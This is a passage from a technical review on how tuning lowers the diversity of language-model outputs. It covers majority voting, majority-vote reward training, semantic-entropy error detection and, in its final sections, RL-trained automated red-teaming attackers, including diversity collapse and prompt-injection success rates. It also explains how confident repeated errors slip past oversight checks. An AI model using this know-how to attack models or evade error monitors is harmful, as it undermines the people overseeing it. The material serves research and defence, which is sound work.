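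Althoubi's experiment switches reasoning on and off but does not vary a policy's entropy through training, so it can't show that preference tuning or RLVR concentrates a model's errors on the same wrong answers. In the before-and-after comparisons in the first section, RLVR lowered answer entropy even on questions the base model almost never solves. This is consistent with such an effect, but those comparisons did not measure how often wrong answers collide. Althoubi's wider comparison of four reasoning configurations with four non-reasoning ones comes a little closer. Every reasoning configuration had a higher collision index on MATH-500 than any non-reasoning one, but several of the configurations come from different model families, so training for reasoning is only one possible cause.

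### Votes that lower accuracy

Voting can lower accuracy on individual questions even when it raises average accuracy. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew at least 64 samples from two small models, neither trained for reasoning, on each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. A vote among 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

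These results are compatible because voting can raise accuracy on a question by more than it can lower it. A correct answer that loses a vote over many samples must have a probability below 50%, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 50 points. With four options, a correct answer can win with a probability just above 25%, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. The largest losses Bahuguna measured were 47 and 46 points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70 points.

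The headline figures make voting look more harmful than it is, because a question counts as harmed even if voting only lowers its accuracy from 2% to zero. The share of harmed questions (about 63%) is also close to the share on which the vote returns a wrong answer (about 69%), so the figures mostly reflect that these models' most common answers to hard questions are usually wrong. Llama-3-8B scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

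The more important result for oversight is that agreement among samples predicted accuracy for one model but not for another. When at least three quarters of Qwen2.5-7B's samples agreed, the most frequent answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% when fewer than half agreed. For Llama-3-8B, the most frequent answer was right slightly less often when agreement was high (28.6%) than when it was low (30.4%). Bahuguna also tested a rule that accepts the answer if at least six of eight samples agree and otherwise votes among 64. It only matched the accuracy of always using 64 samples, so agreement saved computation but did not identify the questions on which voting lowers accuracy.

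Bahuguna could not explain why agreement failed. Althoubi suggests that reasoning concentrates errors, but that can't fully explain the failure, because neither of Bahuguna's models had a reasoning mode. A simpler possibility is that the wrong options in GPQA Diamond are designed to look plausible, and a small model may pick one of them more often than the correct answer.

### What produces a wrong consensus

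A model's samples could agree on a wrong answer for two reasons. The model may have a fixed preference for that answer to the question, so that even independent samples often give it. Or the samples in a batch may be linked in some other way, for instance because one wording of the prompt pushes all of them towards the same mistake. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*.

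From several batches of samples per question, they selected those whose most frequent answer was wrong. For each selected batch, they used the other batches on the same question to estimate how often the model gives each answer. They then simulated independent draws with those frequencies and compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement. If a fixed preference fully explains the real agreement, the two should match.

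Simulated and actual agreement matched almost exactly for five open-weight models on both GPQA Diamond and AIME. For three sizes of GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond but only 59% to 78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 data came from an earlier release by Ding (2026), for which 53 people each wrote their own prompts, whereas every open-weight model received a single fixed prompt. A simulation that let preferences vary from batch to batch more than accounted for the gap on AIME. The difference between the model families may therefore be due to the prompts, but Zhang and colleagues say their data cannot separate the effect of the prompts from that of the models.

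When samples agree because the model has a fixed preference for one answer, drawing more samples from the same prompt only measures that preference more precisely. Fifty matching answers are then weaker evidence that the answer is correct than fifty people working it out separately.

More complex ways of counting the votes don't help much either. Althoubi tested seven methods that weight votes by signs of the model's confidence, across eight model configurations and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain vote. Often the correct answer isn't among the samples. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 competition maths questions to three open reasoning models and took a vote among 16 samples. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the 16 samples included the correct answer only 43% of the time.

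Ma and Zhang then drew eight more answers from the same model and overturned the vote only if enough of them agreed on an alternative. This rarely changed the result, and never did when at least seven had to agree. Asking the model to write eight programs and running them worked better. When at least six programs had to agree, this method corrected 2.6 wrong votes per hundred cases and overturned no correct ones.

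### Rewarding the majority answer

Some developers also use the vote for training. The software samples several answers to a question with no known solution, treats the most frequent answer as correct, and rewards every output that gives it. This makes RLVR possible without labelled data, but when the most frequent answer is wrong, the software rewards the wrong outputs. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which the reward makes the wrong answer more likely and so increases its share of the next vote, while correct outputs get no reward.

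The formula for the optimal policy in the first section shows how quickly this can happen. With $\beta$ set to 0.5 and a policy that gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, rewarding the majority answer raises the wrong answer's probability to 92%. A second round that starts from the new policy raises it to 99%. The chance that eight samples all give the wrong answer rises from 2% to 50% and then to 91%. Disagreement among the samples would almost certainly have revealed a problem with this question before training, but after the second round it usually would not.

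A common training algorithm, GRPO, adds to the pressure on minority answers. It scores each output by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 10 of 16 outputs agree, each of them scores +0.77 and each of the other six scores −1.29. If 15 agree, each scores +0.26 and the remaining one scores −3.87, even if its answer is correct. *JURY-RL* (2026) proves that the penalty on minority answers grows without limit as the consensus strengthens, and argues that it drives the policy's entropy towards collapse.

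The average accuracy of the rewards can hide wrong majority labels. A wrong output that disagrees with a wrong label still correctly gets a reward of zero, so many rewards can be correct even when the label is wrong. In a run on MATH-500, *TRUER* (2026) found that rewards for wrong answers made up 82% of all reward errors in the last part of training.

Yet training on majority votes often works well, and Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why wrong votes don't necessarily reinforce themselves. Training adds up the adjustments from a batch of questions and applies them to one shared set of weights. In their measurements, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. If the adjustments from wrong labels point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, while those from correct labels share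 a direction and add up.

Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice on the same sequence of maths questions, once with true labels and once with majority votes. In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. They also tested the model on 66 hard held-out questions where the majority answer was initially wrong. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority was correct on 13 of these, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

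The cancellation depends on errors being unrelated across questions. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 20% of the true labels at random, the expected direction of training stayed the same. When they flipped the same share by a rule that favoured short wrong answers and penalised long correct ones, the cosine similarity between the expected direction and the correct one fell to 0.29. They expect majority-vote training to fail where a misconception affects many questions, or where training repeats the same questions until errors accumulate. Test-time training repeats questions in this way when it adapts a model to a fixed set. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) models this setting as a race between the leading answers. A habit such as flattering the user would presumably also cause related errors across questions, although Wilson and colleagues studied only maths.

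Even in a setting that favoured majority-vote training, training with true labels gave better results. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a vote among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with true labels. Majority-vote training raised single-sample accuracy much more, by almost 24 points, so it mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have given after a vote.

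Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, tried to stop a mistaken majority from becoming the label. Their method samples answers from the current model, then makes a temporary copy and trains it for one step to lower the probability of the tokens the model was most confident about. It then samples again from the copy. The label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares. If a wrong answer has 60% of the first vote and 20% of the second, while the right answer has 30% and 35%, the harmonic means are 0.30 and 0.32, so the right answer becomes the label. Outputs that match the label earn a reward of 1, and those that match only the original majority earn 0.5.

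The improvement was modest. For Qwen3-8B, average single-sample accuracy over eight benchmarks was 50.9% with this method, 50.2% with ordinary majority-vote training and 53.5% with true labels. Choosing the label by harmonic mean explains only part of the gain. When Du and colleagues used the plain majority label and kept the rest of the method, the average over five benchmarks fell from 56.3% to 56.0%. They acknowledge that the method fails when the original model and its altered copy give the same wrong answer, because training then reinforces the error. *JURY-RL* uses a formal proof, rather than a second vote from the same model, to decide whether to reward the answer chosen by vote. This restricts the method to questions where such a proof is possible.

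## Measuring a model's doubt by how much its answers differ

Semantic entropy scores how unsure a model is by how much its sampled answers disagree. Unlike voting, it also works for answers written as sentences. An operator can set a threshold above which the system withholds the answer or passes it to a person. A low-entropy policy undermines this check if it gives the same answer every time, because the score then stays low even when the answer is wrong.

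### From samples to a score

To compute semantic entropy, software samples several answers to a question and puts answers with the same meaning into one group. A common test has a small language model judge whether each of two answers implies the other. If group $m$ contains a share $p_m$ of the samples, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_m p_m \ln p_m$$

Ten samples that split into groups of five, three and two give

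$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) = 1.03$$

Semantic entropy is 0 when all ten samples fall in a single group and 2.30, the maximum for ten samples, when all ten answers differ. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) converts this score into a confidence, $e^{-SE}$, which is 0.36 for the 5/3/2 split and 1 when all ten samples agree. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that weights each sample by its probability under the model instead of counting all samples equally.

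The score estimates the entropy of the model's answers, and a small sample can miss real variation. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, all ten samples in a batch will agree about 35% of the time. The score is then 0, although the true entropy is 0.33. Grouping the answers can also introduce errors, because a strict test may separate two answers when one includes an extra detail, and a loose test may merge answers that contradict each other.

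### Variation is not the same as ignorance

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, so it reveals errors only where more varied answers are also more likely to be wrong. A model asked ten times to name a prime number may give ten different correct answers, for a semantic entropy of 2.30. The entropy can also be 0 when the answer is false, because a model that has absorbed a popular myth from its training data may repeat it all ten times.

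Even wrong answers hardly differ from sample to sample on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) drew five samples per question and found an average semantic entropy of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. Semantic entropy distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that most errors on TruthfulQA persisted when the prompt changed, while errors on Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, were much more often random. Semantic entropy therefore probably performs near its worst on TruthfulQA.

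### Why sampled confidence can be calibrated

Calibration differs from the ranking that AUROC measures. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A model that is 60% confident on every question and right on 60% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate its errors from its correct answers. A badly calibrated score can still rank answers well. An operator with some labelled answers can correct it by mapping each score to the accuracy observed at that score, but no such mapping can separate questions that have the same score.

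*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether confidence taken from samples is calibrated. They drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They checked how often the largest group was right at each level of confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions.

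Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. A plausible reason is that pretraining penalises miscalibration. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its leading answer to each of some group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving ten points of probability to the other answers would lower the relevant part of the average training loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Pretraining minimises this loss, so it should remove the gap if the adjustment is easy to learn.

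Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds these adjustments, and they offer partial proofs and experimental support. A model has to start adjusting with its first token, so it needs some internal estimate of which answer it will eventually give. To test this, the researchers trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of each model's own answers. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

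Preference tuning no longer rewards a model for being calibrated. If the best available answer has a 60% chance of being right, a policy that maximises expected reward gives that answer every time, with 100% confidence and 60% accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the DPO version of Mistral-7B was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated. Because supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, it does not necessarily make a model overconfident, even when it narrows the model's answers, as it did in the stage-by-stage comparison of OLMo-2.

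Step-by-step reasoning can make even a base model poorly calibrated, because the model usually can't predict its final answer before it has done the working. The error can be underconfidence or overconfidence. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the most common answer from base models that reasoned was almost always right but often had only a modest lead, so the samples suggested far more doubt than was warranted. Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder maths set. An operator who relied on disagreement to decide which answers to review would therefore review too many on GSM8K and too few on the harder set.

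High agreement can also be a poor sign that an answer is correct in larger commercial models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions from the previous section. On 77% of questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement on 62% of questions and was wrong on 36% of those, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher. Ding had no version of either model from before preference tuning, so these results can't show that tuning caused the overconfidence.

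### When every sample falls into one group

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often all of a model's answers to a question have the same meaning. The study sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions. All ten answers fell into one group for 40% of questions when grouped by similar wording, measured by shared letter pairs, and for 79% when grouped by embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers.

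Liu also compared models on the first 200 questions, using the word-overlap measure:

| Model | Questions with one group |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 28.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | 5.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, tuned with DPO | 4.0% |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 1.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B, tuned with DPO and RLVR | 0.5% |

Tuning greatly reduced the diversity of Qwen3-14B's answers, but the other tuned models' answers rarely all fell into one group. The Qwen result therefore isn't representative of tuned models in general.

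The measure is also fragile. Liu capped answers at 40 tokens. When the cap rose to 200 tokens on a subset of 50 questions, the share of questions whose answers all formed one group fell from 32% to 8%, partly because longer answers have more room to differ in wording. The checks on the grouping threshold also contain an error. Liu reports that the share under word overlap rises from 28% to 55% as the required similarity rises from 0.3 to 0.5, but a stricter requirement can only split groups, so the share cannot rise.

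Raising the temperature helped somewhat. In a test with 50 questions and five samples per question, the share of questions whose samples all fell into one group dropped from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5.

Liu reports that semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on questions where all the sampled answers fall into one group. This follows from the definition of AUROC, not from experiment. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. On these questions every score is 0, so every comparison is a tie.

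The share of questions whose answers all fall into one group also isn't enough to tell how well the method works. The table assumes that half of a model's answers are right, that 40% of its questions produce one group, and that the score carries no information about the remaining questions.

| Right answers with one group | Wrong answers with one group | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 0.80 |
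| 40% | 40% | 0.50 |

Unanimity is useful in the top row because it is much more common among right answers, the same condition needed to trust a unanimous vote under Bayes' rule. The share of one-group questions should be read alongside detection over all questions. Liu's overall AUROC for semantic entropy was 0.548 with word overlap and 0.542 with embeddings, so detection was poor with either measure.

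Loss of diversity may not be the main reason. Liu also grouped the answers to 200 of the questions by whether they implied each other. Only 6% to 9% of those questions then had a single group, but the AUROC was still between 0.50 and 0.51. Even when answers fell into several groups, their spread barely predicted correctness, as one would expect from a benchmark of misconceptions. Liu compared base and tuned Qwen3-14B only on diversity, so the comparison doesn't show that tuning made errors harder to detect.

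### Confident errors before and after tuning

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, looked for that effect on 22,267 trivia questions. They report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on tuned ones. Other studies measured much higher values for tuned models on TriviaQA, one of the two question sets Huang and colleagues used. Ma and colleagues measured 0.70 for Qwen3-8B, and Yu and colleagues measured 0.84 for a tuned Llama model. The 0.51 figure comes from an analysis of errors that models made with near certainty. Samples are especially likely to agree on such errors, so the figure probably understates how well semantic entropy detects a normal mix of errors.

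The paper's evidence that tuning produces more confident errors is stronger. It counts an answer as near-certain if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 95%. Across five pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned version made 10 to 35 times as many near-certain errors. The chat format accounted for part of the increase, but the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many when given the same plain prompts as the base models. The exact multiples are uncertain because the base version of Mistral-7B made between 63 and 186 near-certain errors across the paper's tests.

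They also followed one line of models, Tulu 3, through its training stages:

| Stage | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% | 3.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% | 1.94 |

Near-certain errors became almost 14 times as common, while near-certain correct answers became almost four times as common. Near-certain answers from the final model were still right about 87% of the time, down from 96% for the base model. An operator who trusts such answers would therefore accept many more of them from the final model, and a larger share would be wrong.

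In Liu's test, the same final model's answers all fell into one group on only 0.5% of questions. Liu's questions called for sentences, while the trivia answers were about three tokens long. A model can therefore look diverse on one kind of question and overconfident on another.

Errors that a model makes with near certainty also tend to recur when it is sampled again. In a tuned Mistral-7B, repeated sampling at a temperature of 0.7 reproduced 68% of them. At a temperature of 1 this fell to 44%, but most of the added variation was among wrong answers, and the correct answer appeared in only 12% of resamples. The AUROC of agreement on these errors rose only from 0.535 to 0.548.

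### Errors that repeat

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that a model repeats across samples. It calls an error self-consistent if the output produced by taking the most likely token at each step is wrong and 15 further samples at a temperature of 0.5 all have the same meaning as that output. In tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, other errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

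This changes the mix of errors that a detector has to catch. If a small model makes 10 self-consistent errors and 30 scattered ones per hundred questions, and a large model makes 10 and 5, the large model is more accurate, but 67% of its errors are self-consistent, compared with 25% of the small model's. Semantic entropy would then miss most of the large model's errors.

Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy with four models on two question sets. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 when all the errors were scattered and 0.36 to 0.54 when all were self-consistent. The low values again follow largely from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. If every wrong answer has a semantic entropy of 0, none can score above a right answer, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5. It falls below 0.5 because some right answers vary. The measured values can slightly exceed 0.5 because they drew new samples to compute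 the score.

Other detectors also did worse on self-consistent errors, although their scores don't depend on disagreement between answers. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.85 on scattered errors but 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones. Probes of the model's internal activations, trained on the same question set, fell from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86, so the activations also carry less evidence of self-consistent errors.

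Tan and colleagues studied models that had already been tuned, whereas Jin and colleagues tracked confidence during RLVR, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 maths problems. Before training, correct outputs had a higher average log-probability per token than incorrect ones. Training raised this average for both and narrowed the gap between them, so the model became more confident, but its confidence was less useful for telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

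Jin and colleagues then changed entropy directly by adding a term to the training objective. Overconfidence increased when the term penalised entropy and decreased when it rewarded entropy, with the larger of two rewards having the stronger effect. This is better evidence for a causal link than a comparison between finished models, although the added term may affect training in other ways. They measured token probabilities rather than how often the model repeats an answer, so their result is only indirect evidence about semantic entropy.

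Keeping entropy up does not have to make the model less accurate. In another run, adjusting the bonus kept entropy near its level before training. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 contest problems kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus.

### Evidence that doesn't need disagreement

If the samples all agree, a detector can use a different signal of doubt, or the samples can be drawn differently, for instance by beam search or diversity-steered sampling. Of the other signals, token entropy takes the least computation because it requires only one output, along with access to the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services provide. In Liu's test it reached an AUROC of 0.599 over all 790 questions and 0.603 on those whose samples all fell into one group. It did better on GSM8K, at up to 0.724, but answer length alone reached 0.849, and adding token entropy to length gave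 almost no improvement.

Token entropy also does little to catch near-certain errors, because they have low token entropy almost by definition. When Huang and colleagues set an entropy threshold that kept 97% of a model's correct near-certain answers, it removed only 4.8% of the near-certain errors. Checking agreement among ten samples removed 6.8% while losing about as many correct answers.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that semantic entropy detects doubt that token entropy misses. In its example, a model with 0.5 billion parameters answered a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of 0.000, yet five samples included all four options. The two measurements can't describe the same distribution, because a model that gives its answer with more than 99.9% probability would almost never produce four different answers in five draws. The measurements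 probably used different settings, so the example is weak evidence for the paper's claim.

Ma and colleagues use logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each token before converting them into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits. Two tokens with logits of 12 and 8 get probabilities of 98% and 2%, and so do two tokens with logits of 5 and 1. Ma and colleagues argue that the lost information matters, because a model tends to produce larger logits on inputs that resemble its training data. Their score, semantic energy, is

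$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{group}} \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} -z_{i,t}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples, $T_i$ is the length of sample $i$, and $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of its token at position $t$. Lower energy means less doubt. If all the samples are in one group, the score is simply the average logit with its sign reversed, so it can still differ between two unanimous questions.

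Ma and colleagues tested two models on one Chinese and one English question set. On questions where all the sampled answers fell into one group, semantic energy had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, while semantic entropy's is always 0.5. These questions matter because in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. Over all questions, semantic energy had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81, which was 3 to 6 points higher than semantic entropy's. The method still requires several samples, as well as the model's logits. Published token probabilities aren't enough, because converting logits to probabilities discards the information the method uses.

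A second model can provide stronger evidence of whether an answer is wrong. Tan and colleagues feed the question and the first model's answer into another model, the verifier, and train a probe on the verifier's activations to predict whether the answer is wrong. They then take a weighted average of this prediction and that of a probe on the first model, with weights chosen on validation data. On self-consistent errors, the combination raised AUROC from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. When they trained the probes on one question set and tested them on the other, AUROC rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.

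The combined method requires the weights of both models and a set of answers labelled right or wrong, but the verifier alone may be enough. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the verifier, Llama-3.1-70B, reached 0.874, compared with 0.825 for a probe on Qwen's own activations and 0.879 for the two together. Someone who can see only a model's answers could therefore use a probe on an open verifier.

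Checking a model's answers against a second model's works best when the two make different mistakes. On questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) likewise found that whether a prompt leads to a repeated error or to scattered ones depends on the model. But Ding found that GPT-4.1 models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. When two models share a misconception, the second may confirm the first one's error.

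### Training agreement to track correctness

A developer can also change the policy so that its samples disagree when it is wrong. Ordinary RLVR treats wrong outputs the same whether or not they agree with each other. Yu and colleagues add a reward for agreement among correct outputs and for disagreement among wrong ones. If $Q$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and $a$ is the share of the other outputs in the batch for that question that give the same answer, the total reward is

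$$Q + \lambda\,\big[Q\,a + (1-Q)(1-a)\big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. Suppose five of eight outputs are correct and the other three all give the same wrong answer. With $\lambda = 1$, each correct output earns 1.57 and each wrong one earns 0.71. If the three wrong answers all differed, each would earn 1. Correct outputs still earn the most, but the model no longer gains from settling on one wrong answer.

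Yu and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and tested them on HotpotQA and three other question sets. The table gives averages over the four sets. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

| Model | AUROC: before / RLVR / new reward | Calibration error: before / RLVR / new reward |
|---|---|---|
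| Llama | 0.747 / 0.767 / 0.834 | 0.173 / 0.186 / 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.788 / 0.782 / 0.868 | 0.259 / 0.258 / 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.743 / 0.748 / 0.805 | 0.201 / 0.206 / 0.130 |

The new reward improved both measures in all three models. Ordinary RLVR changed them very little, so these runs don't support the view that RLVR always makes semantic entropy much less useful. But the runs were short, with only 10,000 training questions.

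The improvement was largest on the kind of question used in training. For Llama, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.91 on HotpotQA but only from 0.74 to 0.77 on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. All three models were also slightly less accurate on HotpotQA than they were after ordinary RLVR.

The reward formula suggests one reason accuracy might suffer. An output that no other output agrees with earns 1 if it is correct and $\lambda$ if it is wrong. Yu and colleagues raise $\lambda$ above 1 late in training, when they expect correct outputs to be common. On a question that the model still rarely gets right, a unique wrong answer then earns more than the only correct one.

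To use the method, developers must also be able to train the model and have questions with known answers. Huang and colleagues propose a simpler change for developers who use DPO. It limits how far training can push the preferred response ahead of the rejected one, with a tighter limit where the original model was less certain. Compared with standard DPO on Mistral-7B, it reduced near-certain errors by 2.4% after one pass through the data and by 35% after eight, so most of its benefit comes from preventing the damage done by prolonged training.

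## Searching for failures with automated red-teaming

Red-teaming searches for prompts that make a model fail, whereas best-of-n, voting and semantic entropy check a model's outputs to prompts that somebody else supplies. In automated red-teaming, one language model (the attacker) writes a test prompt, the model under test (the target) replies, and a judge, usually a third model, decides whether the reply is a failure. Developers often train the attacker by reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as the reward. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to work by Perez and colleagues in 2022.

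Either the attacker model or the target model can lose diversity. If the attacker repeats itself, the search keeps finding the same failure. If the target gives the same reply to every prompt, the judge gives every attempt the same score, so the scores don't show which attempt came closer to succeeding.

### Coverage and attack success

Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the target fail. Coverage is the share of distinct failure types that the search has reached. If each attempt triggers failure type $i$ with probability $q_i$, then after $n$ independent attempts the expected number of types still missing is

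$$\sum_i (1-q_i)^n$$

Suppose a target has 20 failure types, and every attempt triggers one of them. An attacker that spreads 100 attempts evenly misses 0.1 types on average. An attacker that spends 90% of its attempts on one type and shares the rest evenly among the other 19 misses about 11 types. Both have a success rate of 100%, but the second would need about 960 attempts to match the first attacker's coverage.

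Training usually raises an attacker's success rate while making its attempts less varied, so a more realistic comparison changes both. The even attacker finds 15.6 of the 20 types if 30% of its attempts succeed, while the concentrated attacker finds 8.2 if 90% of its attempts succeed. The concentrated attacker succeeds three times as often but finds about half as many types.

Varied attacks are no better if they all fail, because coverage is then zero. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reports that earlier automated red-teamers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce novel attacks that did not work.

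### How training narrows the attacker

Bullwinkel and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and a target with GRPO, which scores each output relative to its group. The attacks worked well, but their diversity tended to collapse. Two recent techniques for preventing entropy loss did not solve the problem.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reproduced the collapse with Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and Phi-4-mini as the target. The attacker's reward depended only on whether its attacks succeeded. In each of 12 rounds, Tava updated the attacker twice and then trained the target with DPO to refuse the attacks that had worked. The attacker then wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours that were not in its training set.

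If $d_b$ is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of the attacks written for behaviour $b$, the diversity that the attacker retained is

$$\frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})}$$

The table shows the results after the last round. Tava measured success against the original target, so the target's own training does not affect these figures.

| Run | Diversity retained | Diversity retained, comparing attacks of similar length | First attempt succeeds: before → after |
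|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% → 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% → 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% → 77% |

The attacks became far more successful but lost almost 40% of their initial spread. Part of this loss occurred because the attacks got longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Tava also stopped training after seeing all three runs fall below a preset threshold of 0.75, which makes the result look somewhat more certain than it is.

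In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tested one possible cause of the attacker's loss of diversity. The target may have learned to refuse most kinds of attack, leaving the attacker with only a few that worked. Tava compared ordinary training with a run in which the target never changed and another in which the attacker learned at half the speed.

| Training | Diversity retained, 12 attacker updates | Diversity retained, 24 attacker updates | Share of attacks that succeed, 24 updates |
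|---|---|---|---|
| Target also trained | 0.89 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Target fixed | 0.50 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Target trained, attacker at half speed | 1.00 | 0.71 | 53% |

The attacker lost diversity sooner against a fixed target than against an adapting one, but ended at about the same level, so the target's adaptation delayed the loss but did not cause it. However, there was only one run of each kind, and the first two runs already differed noticeably after two updates, when their settings were still the same.

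The success-only reward probably made the attacks less varied. At every update of the three earlier runs, including the first, successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks. New attacks that resembled a previous success also worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than other attacks. Rewarding success therefore moves the attacker towards a narrower group of attacks each time. This explanation fits the records, but it has not been tested directly because Tava did not vary the reward.

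A small advantage was enough for one pattern to take over. Late in the run with both models in training, 83% to 88% of attacks shared the same four-word opening. Those attacks succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%, so the attacker had largely stopped using alternatives that still worked about half the time. The formula for the optimal policy in the first section shows why. Tava set the KL penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, to 0.005. Ignoring GRPO's rescaling of rewards, a ten-point lead in success rate then multiplies the odds of the better pattern over the other by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, at the optimum. Training stops far short of the optimum but moves toward it.

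Diversity also fell only after much of the gain in success. After eight updates in the same run, at least one of eight attacks succeeded on 92% of the behaviours, and diversity was still about 10% above its starting level. Further training mainly made single attempts more reliable. Someone who wants to find many failures could therefore keep the attacks from early in training instead of using only the final attacker.

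Developers already use this kind of training at a large scale. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an internal red-teaming model trained against a varied group of targets that learn to resist it. OpenAI argues that improving targets force the attacker to find more diverse attacks. In Tava's experiments, improving targets only delayed the narrowing of attacks. The two results may not be comparable, because each update to Tava's target took about 12 optimiser steps, while OpenAI used as much compute as in some of its largest post-training runs.

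OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of a set of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, and that an early version found a new class of attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI gives no figure for the diversity of these attacks, so the low failure rate could mean that few failures remain, or that GPT-Red concentrates on failures that training has already fixed.

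### When every attempt gets the same score

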